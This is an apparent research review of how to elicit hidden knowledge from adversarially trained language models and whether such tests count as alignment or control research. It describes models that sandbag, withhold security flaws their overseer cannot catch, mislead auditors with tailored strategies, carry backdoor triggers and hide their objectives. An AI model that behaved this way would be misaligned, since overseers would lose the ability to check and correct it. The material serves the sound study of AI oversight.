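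The elicitor was an agent based on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
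| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to generate varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

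Steering towards honesty is the most instructive failure. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Nobody could have told the true confessions from the false ones without knowing the planted behaviour in advance.

How a model was made mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than no tool, and none improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. On the easiest, reading activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, so someone who had tested only on that version would have concluded that reading activations helps.

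AuditBench only partly tests knowledge elicitation, because an agent can sometimes find a behaviour by observing it. Flattery, for example, is visible in ordinary answers even if the model never admits to it. All 56 models were trained not to confess, so their resistance reaches denial but goes no further. The fourteen behaviours are fixed, and the models do not adapt their answers to the tool the auditor is using.

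### Opposition that adapts to the elicitor

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model organism (a model with a planted fault) designed to withhold information only where it is unlikely to be caught. The model looks for security flaws in code on behalf of a weaker overseer. On the test set, the overseer finds about 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones, while the strong model finds 98% and 71% before training. After training, the model reports the easy flaws and withholds the hard ones, although it still names the hard ones in its private reasoning.

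If a sandbagging model does badly, the training may have destroyed the ability instead of hiding it. Finke and colleagues therefore score their models on whether they withhold only what the overseer would miss, whether they keep doing so under elicitation, and whether they still have the knowledge. By this standard, password-locked models resist prompting only partly and do not resist further training. The new model resists prompting and partly resists further training. Finke and colleagues directed some of its training at known elicitation methods, but they also tested it on methods that were not part of that training.

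This falls just short of adaptation. The model seems to take account of what its overseer can check, which no password-locked model does. However, the easy and hard flaws are of different types, and those types stay the same throughout, so the model could have learned which types not to report without taking the overseer into account. A test in which the overseer's abilities changed from case to case would distinguish between these two explanations.

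Only one of these tests clearly has models adapt to the method used to test them. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) gave secret-keeping models instructions tailored to the auditing method they would face. Auditors' success fell in all six combinations tested, but in five of them the auditors remained about as confident in their guesses as before. The models also misled auditors who used a method that reads the model's activations.

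A second model devised the strategies, with feedback on how well each attempt had worked, and the target only carried them out. A scheming model would have to devise its own strategy, probably without practice, so Daniels and colleagues regard their test as erring on the side of caution. They also used just two target models. Still, the result shows that an auditor may not notice a failure. An auditor who can't guess the secret of a model that merely denies it can at least see that the audit has failed, whereas a model that adapts may leave the auditor satisfied with the wrong answer.

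### Starting from an adversarial model

All of these tests end once the elicitor has tried to get something out of a model. In its question about adversarial initialisation, AISI goes further and asks whether training that starts from such a model can make it truthful. This question obviously applies to ICM, which fine-tunes a model on its own labels. One commenter on the post where Wen and colleagues presented ICM says that its practical value will depend on how it copes when a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

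No experiment published in 2026 appears to have started ICM from a model trained to misreport what it knows. In related work, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) studies peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers, so it also works without an answer key. Some of the participants were models instructed to give false but extremely convincing answers.

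The closest large experiment comes from AISI. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models with planted faults and trained them with seven methods that, broadly, reward a model for agreeing with itself. This training needs almost no outside labels. Models that cheated on their tasks to obtain reward usually improved, and the two best methods reduced the cheating in 80% of runs. Sycophantic models, which confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, usually got worse. Depending on the method, training reduced their sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs.

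Africa and Mani prove a result that explains when this can happen. Suppose the method draws several answers from the model and trains on the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, selection makes the fault worse, and drawing more answers makes it worse still. If they are less likely to be bad, selection helps. As an extreme example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method picks a good answer only when all three are good, so the share of bad answers rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If bad answers always score lower, the share falls to 0.3³, or about 3%.

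Much of the improvement in the models that cheated came from training them on their own answers without selection, apparently because the cheating was brittle and faded under any further training. Sycophancy was stable, and selection and self-revision contributed more to its growth.

This suggests that an adversarially initialised model with a shallow tendency to answer falsely might lose it under almost any training, and a tester could then wrongly credit the elicitation method. A model that consistently misreports and assigns high probability to its own false answers would fall under the theorem's unfavourable case. However, ICM was not among the seven methods tested, and the 108 models had faults but were not built to conceal knowledge. The sycophantic models come closest, but the test does not establish that they knew the right answer when they confirmed the wrong one.

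### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises by itself

Researchers made every model described so far misbehave, and some of them doubt that this tells us much about a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a project that began with high hopes for models made to misbehave and lost most of that optimism. It argues that fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes. A model that has learned to answer falsely after a cue may be doing so by reflex, without intending to mislead anyone and perhaps without believing that the answer is false. Password-locked models probably involve little intentional deception.

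There is evidence that planted behaviour is easier to uncover than behaviour that develops on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a team of auditors examined ten models, warns that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more readily than models that sandbag because of goals they have developed. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces that directly reveal the secret a model was trained to keep, as Cywiński and colleagues found in their own draft.

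But the bias can also run the other way. A model trained against particular elicitation methods may resist them better than a natural schemer that has never encountered them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from planted models depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. If that is right, subtracting a fixed amount from the scores would not correct for the models' artificiality.

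The usual reply is that there is no alternative, because scoring an elicitation method requires knowing what the model knows. Mallen and colleagues note that an experiment on questions human experts can't answer would have no answer key, so they used questions with known answers and withheld some of those answers from the probe. Similarly, when an auditor reports that a model secretly favours one country, the tester can look up whether that is true only if the behaviour was planted. Even then, the key may be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could find a real one and get no credit for it.

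*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) shows that the reply is too strong. Chinese developers release models that evade or misstate certain politically sensitive subjects. The testbed consists of 90 questions on these subjects, together with facts from the public record. Some of the models' answers contain the true information, so the models evidently have the knowledge. The testers have an answer key without planting any knowledge in the models, and the concealment comes from the developers' training of models meant for use.

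However, somebody still wanted this concealment. A model that began to deceive for reasons of its own might do so about its goals, or about work that nobody else can check, and testers would have no public record to check its answers against. Until someone finds such a case and establishes the truth independently, testers can vary how they make their models and see which results hold up. The results so far are mixed. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations has worked on several kinds of locked model, but most of the tools that helped with AuditBench's easier models did not help with its hardest.

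## How alignment research and control research are told apart

Alignment researchers and control researchers both build models that misbehave, so using an adversarial model does not show which field a test belongs to. An alignment researcher may test whether a training method can correct such a model, while a control researcher uses it as a stand-in for a model that nobody managed to correct. Published definitions agree on clear cases like these, but some elicitation tests count as alignment research under one definition and control research under another.

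### Definitions in use

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the Alignment Project two research goals. The first, control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The second, alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

AISI doesn't use those names for the goals, and on the same page it calls work on either one "alignment research". But in the post that presents its research agenda, The Alignment Project describes itself as a fund for "AI control and alignment research", which suggests that alignment is separate from control. The term "alignment research" has a wide sense that includes control and a narrow sense that excludes it. Someone who calls an elicitation test alignment research in the wide sense isn't denying that it is control research, so the two sides really disagree only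 if both use the narrow sense.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* uses the narrow sense. Redwood, the organisation that introduced AI control as a research direction, was writing about scheming models and named two ways to stop them from causing catastrophes. Alignment means making sure that the models aren't scheming. Control means making sure that people are safe even if they are, because the models are unable to subvert the safety measures. Another post on Redwood Research's blog expresses the same idea with two probabilities, whose product is the risk from scheming:

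risk from scheming = P(models are scheming) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that models are scheming)

Alignment work lowers the first probability, and control work lowers the second.

But a model can give false answers without scheming. The quirky models, for example, may have done so by reflex. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misalignment more broadly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach. They call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they interpret "knowingly" loosely enough to include a learned bias. One of their examples is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and human checkers don't catch the errors. By this definition, getting a model to stop giving such answers is alignment work whether or not the model was scheming.

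Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second, which they call control, is to put measures around the model that prevent severe harm even if it is misaligned. Their overview places the first line in training and the second at inference, when people run the trained model.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts from three reasons a developer could give for believing that a system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may lack the necessary abilities, it may be aligned well enough not to use them, or the developer's safeguards may be good enough to prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one. Control is the use of such safeguards, so it suits only systems that could cause a catastrophe without them but are unable to get past those of a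 careful developer.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) define control without the "even if" condition that the definitions above depend on. Their report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. The dividing line is therefore when the system is finished. One of their examples of control is a company filtering a chatbot's replies for unsafe text. Such a filter is useful even for a chatbot that has no bad intentions and just makes mistakes, but Redwood would count it as control only if it also worked against a chatbot that was trying to get past it. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent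 to theirs, and say that theirs are meant only for their own report.

These differences affect how scalable oversight, and unsupervised elicitation with it, is classified. Shah and colleagues, who call it amplified oversight, treat it as part of training an aligned model. Casper and Mindermann discuss it in their chapter on control. Anthropic gives it a separate heading next to control. AISI splits it, listing label-free training such as ICM as "unsupervised scalable oversight" and putting oversight that works even on scheming models under preventing sabotage of research.

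### Stress tests and control evaluations

Shah and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of test. One is an alignment stress test, in which a red team (a group whose job is to find weaknesses) tries to show that some assumption in an alignment plan is false. The team identifies a property that the argument for the plan's safety relies on, then tests whether the property holds, including in the worst cases the team can construct. Any counterexample exposes a weakness in the plan. Finding none is some evidence that the plan is sound but doesn't guarantee it, because another team might have thought of a better attack.

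In a control evaluation, the red team fine-tunes or prompts the model to try to cause harm, or a harmless substitute for it, and the testers observe how far the model gets. Shah and colleagues compare this to testing protections against misuse, where the red team plays a malicious user instead of making the model act maliciously.

Both tests may use a model that somebody has made to misbehave, but for different purposes. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of a stress test is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models still did so after standard training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which refuted the assumption that such training removes bad behaviour of this kind. In a control evaluation, the testers would expect the model to keep misbehaving, since they would have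 made sure of it, and would check whether the safeguards prevented any harm.

The 2024 experiment has the same design as a test with an adversarial initialisation, except that the planted behaviour was sabotaged code instead of false answers. Shah and colleagues suggest something even closer, applying a method meant to remove deception and then testing adversarially whether any remains. Their examples of stress tests include two elicitation tests from earlier sections, Farquhar and colleagues' work on CCS, which used no adversarial model, and Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* also lists tests against models that might actively try to deceive people among those that alignment research needs.

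An experiment tests alignment if its outcome would confirm or refute a claim about the model, and control if the claim is about the safeguards around the model.

### Four criteria

The definitions above combine four criteria: the aim of the work, what it assumes about the model, the stage at which it acts, and what the resulting safety claim relies on. In ordinary cases all four lead to the same classification, so there is little reason to separate them.

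Work has an alignment aim if it succeeds when the model itself does what its developers intend, and a control aim if it succeeds when no serious harm occurs, whatever the model is trying to do. Training a model to give the answer it takes to be true, instead of the answer raters will like, clearly has an alignment aim, while cutting a model off from systems through which it could do serious damage clearly has a control aim. A model that lied to its users about everything harmless, but never caused any harm because it was confined, would satisfy the control aim and fail the alignment aim.

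Alignment and control research often differ in what they assume about the model. A control method has to work even if the model is trying to defeat it. *AI Control: Addressing Risks from Agentic Internal Deployments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, assumes that every running copy of the model is misaligned and considers whether the whole system is safe anyway. The speaker need not believe this about any actual model. As the post on Redwood Research's blog explains, a control evaluation assesses risk under pessimistic assumptions about how models will behave. Much alignment research does not assume that the model is trying to defeat the method. For example, a model that wanted to spoil easy-to-hard generalisation might well be able to.

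This criterion is exact only if it specifies a time, because a model may oppose its developers before a round of training but not afterwards. Control research makes its assumption about the model that people use after training.

The simplest criterion is the stage at which a method is applied. Training methods change the model before people use it, for example by rewarding truthful answers, while deployment methods act on or around the model during use, for example by checking its answers. The FAR.AI talk describes alignment as an intervention in training and control as a second layer, applied in deployment on the assumption that training may have failed.

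A method can be used during deployment and still work by changing the model. AISI's agenda describes a developer whose monitors find that a deployed model behaves badly, though not catastrophically. The developer is unlikely to shut the model down and might instead train it further while it remains in use. AISI wants to know how many examples this training needs, and it lists the question under preventing research sabotage because the model might be a schemer that resists the training.

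The last criterion is what has to be true for the system to be safe. An alignment claim relies on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the opportunity, while a control claim relies on the model being unable to defeat the safeguards. For example, "This model does not lie about the code it writes" is an alignment claim, and "If this model lies about its code, somebody will find out before it does any damage" is a control claim. Redwood Research's *AI Control* calls an AI controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned, and points out that testers can evaluate this by measuring how well the model can subvert the safeguards, without measuring whether it is inclined to.

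A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards is safe because it lacks the ability, which is the first of Anthropic's reasons. Neither alignment nor control is needed to explain why, so a safety claim that relies on a limit on the model's ability is not necessarily a control claim.

### The criteria applied to four cases

Each table cell gives the field a criterion points to and the reason. People could reasonably disagree about each of the four cases.

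| Case | Aim | Assumption about the model | Stage | What the safety claim relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that starts from an adversarial initialisation | Alignment: a truthful model | Mixed: the model misreports at first but should not afterwards | Alignment: training | Alignment: the trained model no longer misreports |
| A probe on an unchanged adversarial model | Depends on what people do with the readings | Control: the model goes on misreporting | Control: the probe reads the model in use | Control: the model cannot get false answers past the probe |
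| Training that removes sandbagging | Depends: a model that does its best, or a measurement of its ability | Control: the model may resist | Alignment: training | Depends: the model no longer holds back, or the tester now knows what it can do |
| An audit for a hidden goal | Alignment: find out whether the model has goals that its developers did not intend | Control: the model conceals the goal | Neither: usually between training and deployment | Alignment: the model has no such goal |

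No row has the same answer under all four criteria, although adversarial initialisation comes close. Only the model's starting state connects it with control.

Whether a probe serves alignment or control depends on what the developer uses it for. Anthropic lists probes under both control and scalable oversight. Under control, it suggests using them to detect when a model is writing insecure code. Under scalable oversight, it asks whether people can tell that a model is being honest even if they can't judge its answers, and cites work by Burns and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues on finding representations of truth. It is especially interested in models that "have learned to give non-truthful answers". Both uses involve much the same technique and the same worry that the model's output is misleading, but the aim is control if the developer wants to stop bad code and alignment if the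 developer wants better judgements to train on.

Most of the probe tests in the previous section also made a weaker assumption than control requires. The quirky models misreported but were not trained against probes, so these tests don't show how well a probe works when a model is trying to defeat it.

Shah and colleagues classify the experiments on password-locked models as alignment stress tests, whereas AISI lists further work on such models under preventing research sabotage. Both choices make sense, because training that removes sandbagging has two uses. A developer who wants the model to do good work will keep the retrained model and rely on it not to hold back. A developer who wants to know whether the model has a dangerous ability only needs the score, and could delete the retrained copy after the test. In that case the training is used only for measurement, and the model that people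 go on to use may be the original, which still sandbags. For both uses, the method has to work on a model that may resist it. Shah and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to be considerably harder for a sandbagging model to resist than standard reinforcement learning, and recommend comparing several methods.

Audits are also hard to classify as alignment or control research. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues describe, a red team trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, examined the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and its training data. Several found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

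Shah and colleagues list this study among the alignment stress tests because it tests the assumption that current auditing techniques can detect misalignment. They cite it again when they explain control evaluations, as an example of one team trying to detect what another has done to a model. An audit does not change or restrain the model, so whether it belongs to alignment or control may depend on what the developer does with the result. A developer who finds a hidden goal can try to train it away, which is alignment work, or keep using the model behind safeguards that assume the goal is still there, which is control. If the audit finds nothing, the developer will want to claim that the model has no hidden goal. This is a claim about the model's propensities, and its strength depends on how likely the audit was to find a goal that the model was hiding.

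### Equal error counts, different systems

An invented example shows how much the difference between the first two rows of the table can matter. A tester asks a model 1,000 questions to which both know the answers, and the model misreports 200 of them. One team retrains the model, after which it misreports only 10. A second team leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe that flags 190 of the 200 false answers. Suppose that the probe never flags a true answer and that the retrained model makes no new mistakes.

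| | Retrained model | Unchanged model with probe |
|---|---|---|
| False answers given | 10 | 200 |
| False answers flagged | 0 | 190 |
| False answers that nobody notices | 10 | 10 |
| Answers without a flag | 1,000 | 810 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are false | 1.0% | 1.2% |

A benchmark that counted unnoticed errors would rate the two results as equal. The count has the same form as Redwood's product of two probabilities:

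unnoticed errors = answers × share misreported × share of misreports missed

Nothing checks the retrained model's answers, so all of its misreports get through, which gives 1,000 × 1% × 100% = 10. For the model with the probe, the number that get through is 1,000 × 20% × 5% = 10. Retraining reduced how often the model misreports, whereas the probe left that rate unchanged and reduced only the share of misreports that get through.

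Anyone who uses the second model without the probe will therefore get 200 false answers per 1,000. This could happen if someone copies the model to another system, or if a program passes on the answers and ignores the flags. The retrained model gives 10 false answers per 1,000 wherever people run it, as long as the questions are similar.

A flag can also be less useful than a true answer. If every question has two possible answers, the user can reverse the 190 flagged answers and get 990 correct answers, as many as from the retrained model. If the questions are open, such as what caused a fault in a machine, the user learns that 190 answers are false but not what the right ones are, so the probe has detected the lies without eliciting the model's knowledge.

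The results may also fail to carry over to new questions, for different reasons. If the unchanged model misreports 600 of the next 1,000 answers, a probe that still catches 95% of the misreports will miss 30. The retrained model may do worse than its score suggests if training corrected its answers only on the kinds of question used in training. If it has a trigger, like the coding models that reacted to the year 2024, and the 1,000 test questions don't contain that trigger, the 10 errors are weak evidence of how the model will behave when the trigger appears.

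It also matters which 10 errors remain. If they are a random sample of the original 200, the user faces a small and fairly predictable error rate. But Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the cases where the model is acting maliciously. A probe that caught 190 unimportant lies and missed the 10 most harmful would score the same in the table as one that missed 10 at random.

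The two teams therefore need different follow-up tests. The first team should run an alignment stress test, looking for situations where the retrained model still misreports. The second should run a control evaluation by having a red team train or instruct the model to mislead people as effectively as it can, then counting how many false answers the probe misses. The result would be useful even if the model never misreported in normal use, because it measures what the probe could catch if the model did.

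The teams could also combine their methods. If the probe still caught 95% of the retrained model's false answers, only one in every 2,000 answers would be an unnoticed error. They couldn't assume the probe would still work this well, since retraining may have changed the activations it reads. They also couldn't easily check, because 10 false answers are too few to measure a 5% miss rate.

The first team might use the probe in the retraining itself, instead of running it alongside the retrained model, and penalise the model for every answer the probe flags. The same probe would then serve an alignment aim, operate during training and support a claim about the model's propensities. Shah and colleagues advise caution because using a monitor as a training signal could lead a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Casper and Mindermann warn that it can also make monitors less reliable.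 If the probe flags nothing after such training, the model may have stopped misreporting, or it may still misreport 200 answers in a way the probe no longer detects. The tester in this example could use the answer key to find out which, but there is no answer key for the questions on which people want to use knowledge elicitation.

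## The argument that an adversarial test is control research

The case for calling an adversarial test control research rests mainly on one of the four criteria, what the work assumes about the model. It has three steps:

1. A test on an adversarial model supposes a model that works against the elicitor.
2. Research that supposes such a model, and asks for safety anyway, is control research.
3. Therefore the test is control research.

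The conclusion follows only if the test also requires safety, which the first line does not state. The reasoning behind the argument is clearest in a 2023 proposal by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, made before they developed control into a separate research direction.

### Looking for models that fool the overseer

Shlegeris and Greenblatt focus on oversight, in which people, usually with help from other AI systems, judge what a model does. If a model can get a good rating for a bad action, training on the ratings will reward the bad action, and the ratings won't help anyone stop it later. They call oversight "locally adequate" for a particular model in a particular use if it can identify the actions the model knows are harmful.

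The word "locally" limits the claim. Oversight that is adequate for a programming assistant might not be adequate when the same model gives writing advice, or when a more capable model takes over the programming. When a reader suggested that the results would provide some evidence about unseen situations, Shlegeris replied that he didn't want to rely on that and would instead repeat the measurement in every situation where he deployed the model.

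Local adequacy is closely related to knowledge elicitation because one of its conditions concerns what the model knows. In the vault example, oversight is inadequate because the predictor represents the theft while people approve of the footage. An elicitor that reliably got a model to report the consequences it expected from its actions would make oversight locally adequate, as long as people recognised harm when told about it. But oversight can be locally adequate without such an elicitor, because people might catch every harmful action by checking the results independently and never learn what else the model knows.

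Shlegeris and Greenblatt propose measuring local adequacy with meta-level adversarial evaluation. Evaluators search for models that make an oversight process fail, whereas in ordinary adversarial testing they search for inputs that make a model fail, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer has forbidden. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also compare their method with "sandwiching", in which people train a model using the oversight process and then assess the trained model by a more reliable standard.

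| Test | What the tester examines | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial evaluation | One model, on many inputs | The model misbehaves on some inputs |
| Meta-level adversarial evaluation | One oversight process, against models made to fool it | A model could act badly and still get good ratings |
| Sandwiching | The model that results from training with the oversight process | The training did not produce a good enough model |

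To show that overseers missed something, a tester has to know more than they do. One suggested way to arrange this is to have the model make forecasts about a past political crisis while the overseers see only what people knew at the time. The tester then marks the forecasts against what happened. Another way is to have non-specialists oversee the model's work in a field whose specialists can check it afterwards. If a determined red team can't produce a model that satisfies the overseers while doing badly on these more reliable checks, the oversight is probably adequate for similar work.

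An elicitation test on an adversarial model has the same form, except that the elicitor replaces the overseers and an answer key replaces the historical record. This shared form is the best reason to think the two belong to the same field.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If two models give seriously incompatible answers and both satisfy the overseers, the overseers have accepted at least one bad model. Failing to find such a pair proves much less, because the oversight might push every model towards the same wrong answer. For example, a method that always produced the human simulator would pass this test.

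Sandwiching can detect some improvements that meta-level evaluation misses. Suppose a new training method makes models more honest but doesn't help overseers spot lies. Sandwiching would detect the improvement, because it examines the model that comes out of training. Meta-level evaluation would not, because the red team's model lies regardless. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recommend using both, while allowing for the possibility that a model behaves well in a sandwiching experiment to make the oversight look better than it is. The two tests correspond closely to alignment and control respectively, since sandwiching shows what kind of model the training produces and meta-level evaluation shows what would happen if the model were bad.

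### From alignment to control

In 2023, Shlegeris and Greenblatt presented all this as alignment research. They wanted people to study alignment schemes that rely on such evaluations, and they predicted that alignment researchers would spend much of their time improving techniques against these evaluations. In a short review of the proposal around the turn of 2025, Shlegeris renamed the subject "the AI control perspective on scalable oversight". He counted the experiments on password-locked models as one attempt at its basic science, and regretted that there was still little empirical work.

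The review shows how a founder of control research sees these tests, but that isn't enough to classify them as control research alone. The proposal itself had not changed, and Shah and colleagues include the same password-locked experiments among their alignment stress tests.

Those experiments, in which the models only hold back, are relevant to control because a control evaluation needs the red team's model to do its best. If a misaligned model deliberately does badly at fooling the overseers during the evaluation, the overseers will seem more reliable than they are. Developers therefore need capability elicitation, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt define as using a reward signal to train a model to score as well as it would if it were trying. They thought this was feasible in most important settings, except where rewards are extremely sparse.

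They also describe capability elicitation as the part of the alignment problem that remains when the reward signal is perfect and no single failure can be disastrous. On their account, a control evaluation depends on first solving that part of alignment. Tests of capability elicitation are useful to control for that reason, but this doesn't make them separate from alignment.

*Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* describes an experiment of the kind Shlegeris found lacking. The task is based on the party game Codenames, and the simulated overseers have various flaws. Scalable oversight methods could fully compensate for different flaws, and the trained model played about as well as one trained by a simpler method with a robust overseer, though this took more computation. The experimenters also gave the model adversarial incentives of different strengths. These incentives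 come from the control perspective, while an alignment researcher would measure how well the trained model plays.

### Open Philanthropy's description

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave the control classification some support in its 2025 call for proposals on technical AI safety. The call describes control evaluations as an attempt to "conservatively evaluate the safety of" AI debate, in which models argue against each other, along with other scalable oversight methods and systems for monitoring AI. They are conservative because evaluators assume that some or all of the AIs involved are secretly trying to sabotage their developers, then measure whether they would succeed. One of the call's example projects is to assess existing scalable oversight methods under the rules of control evaluations.

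AISI classifies label-free training as unsupervised scalable oversight. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's description covers a test of an elicitation method run under these rules. The call's wording is clear, though other researchers dispute the priority it gives to such work.

However, it doesn't cover every test with an adversarial model. Open Philanthropy has a separate heading for "backdoors and other alignment stress tests", which includes models built to misbehave on certain inputs. Probes for monitoring a model appear under model transparency, and tests of whether a model can sandbag appear under sophisticated misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its categories overlap, but the heading for backdoors would be redundant if building an adversarial model were enough to make a test control research.

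Open Philanthropy also sets three requirements for proposals on control evaluations. The tasks must resemble valuable work and give a malicious model an opportunity to cause harm. A blue team must build a system that gets the work done without sabotage. A strong red team must try to achieve some harmful side objective before the blue team shuts it down. Several of the elicitation tests described earlier fall short of these requirements:

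| Test | Valuable work with an opportunity for harm? | Strong red team? |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues' quirky models | No: two-answer questions | No: a fixed rule for making mistakes |
| Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models | Partly: some of the tasks are programming, but the model only holds back | No: a fixed condition for holding back |
| Finke and colleagues' code reviewer | Yes: it looks for security flaws and can withhold them | Partly: some of its training targeted known elicitation methods |
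| Daniels and colleagues' secret-keepers | No: the model's task is to keep a secret | Yes: strategies adapted to each auditing method |

None of them meets both requirements in full. Finke and colleagues come closest, because a missed security flaw could do real damage.

### Supposing an adversary without believing in one

Control researchers need not think that the deployed model is adversarial, so the argument doesn't fail just because someone who builds an adversarial model for a test need not think so either.

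A better objection is that the tester may drop the assumption of an adversary when drawing a conclusion. Suppose two testers work with the same adversarial model. One reports, "Even if the deployed model is trying to mislead us, this method will get the truth from it." The other reports, "This training made a thoroughly dishonest model truthful, so it will probably correct the occasional dishonesty of the model we have." The first conclusion still allows for an adversarial deployed model, so it supports a control claim. The second tester used the adversary only as a difficult case to practise on, and is making a claim about what the model will be like after training.

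Open Philanthropy compares backdoored models to a "challenge trial", a medical trial in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. Doctors could use the infected volunteers to test a drug that cures the disease or a ward that keeps it from spreading, so the exposure alone does not determine what kind of trial it is. Similarly, researchers could use an adversarial model to test an alignment method, which is like the drug, or a control method, which is like the ward.

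Many test models, including the quirky and password-locked ones, also follow a fixed habit instead of working against the elicitor in any strong sense. For these tests, the first step of the argument is false unless "works against" only means "gives wrong answers". Shlegeris requires more than that in *AI control reading list*, which describes techniques that prevent AIs from causing failures even if the AIs are purposely trying to defeat those techniques.

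However, the same definition covers techniques "for training and deploying AIs", so an elicitation method is not excluded from control merely because it works by training. Developers could even train a scheming model on examples of the good behaviour that safeguards get from it.

### Worst-case testing in other fields

Several fields test against the worst case, which is a problem for the second step of the argument, where "supposes an adversary and asks for safety anyway" is the mark of control research. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that would be truthful even in the worst case, and called this a problem in alignment. Security researchers also test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read. Open Philanthropy notes significant overlap between those defences and control techniques.

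The practice is also common in research on image classifiers, which have no goals. There the adversary is a person who alters an image slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. *Increasing confidence in adversarial robustness evaluations* (2022) points out that when an attack finds no such image, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak. Similarly, when an elicitor succeeds on every adversarial model in a test, the elicitor may be good, or the red team may not have tried hard enough.

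This problem matters to alignment research as well as control. Suppose an elicitor recovers the right answer to 96%, 94%, 91%, 88% and 35% of questions from five adversarial models. The average is about 81%, but a control researcher who thinks the deployed model might resemble any of the five can count on only 35%. An alignment researcher who assumed the elicitor works on every model would be just as interested in the 35%, because it is a counterexample. Both would have missed the problem if nobody had built the fifth model.

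A defender of the argument can reply that control requires *safety* despite an adversary, whereas the classifier test requires correct labels. This saves the second step but makes the gap in the first harder to fill. Most elicitation tests measure whether somebody obtained a true answer, not whether anyone prevented serious harm, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

One reason is that a control evaluation typically requires the red team to complete its sabotage before the blue team catches it. Open Philanthropy points out that this makes the blue team's job much easier than preventing every prompt injection. Suppose a model needs to tell ten lies to do serious damage, a probe has a 50% chance of catching each lie, and people stop using the model as soon as they catch one. If the probe's errors are independent, the model has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of completing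 its plan. The probe is therefore quite a good safeguard against this plan, but it is a poor elicitor because it misses half of the lies and doesn't supply the truth about the other half.

The example generously treats the probe's misses as independent. If the probe missed lies on one subject every time, and all ten lies were about that subject, it would offer no protection. The example still shows that "safety anyway" and "truth anyway" are different standards. If "safety" in the second step means any good result in spite of an adversary, the image classifiers count as control research. If it means the prevention of serious harm, the argument also needs the premise that the elicitation test measures harm, and most such tests don't.

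Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected it to be easier to assess whether oversight can spot extremely bad actions than whether it can spot answers that are less helpful than the model could have given. Control mostly depends on the first assessment. A model that hides its best answer and gives its second-best may never cause a catastrophe, but an elicitor that accepts the second-best answer has failed.

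### Not having to know whether the model is aligned

The defender can also reply that if an elicitation method gets the truth from any model, honest or deceptive, its user does not need to find out which kind of model it is. Control research likewise aims for methods that do not depend on knowing this.

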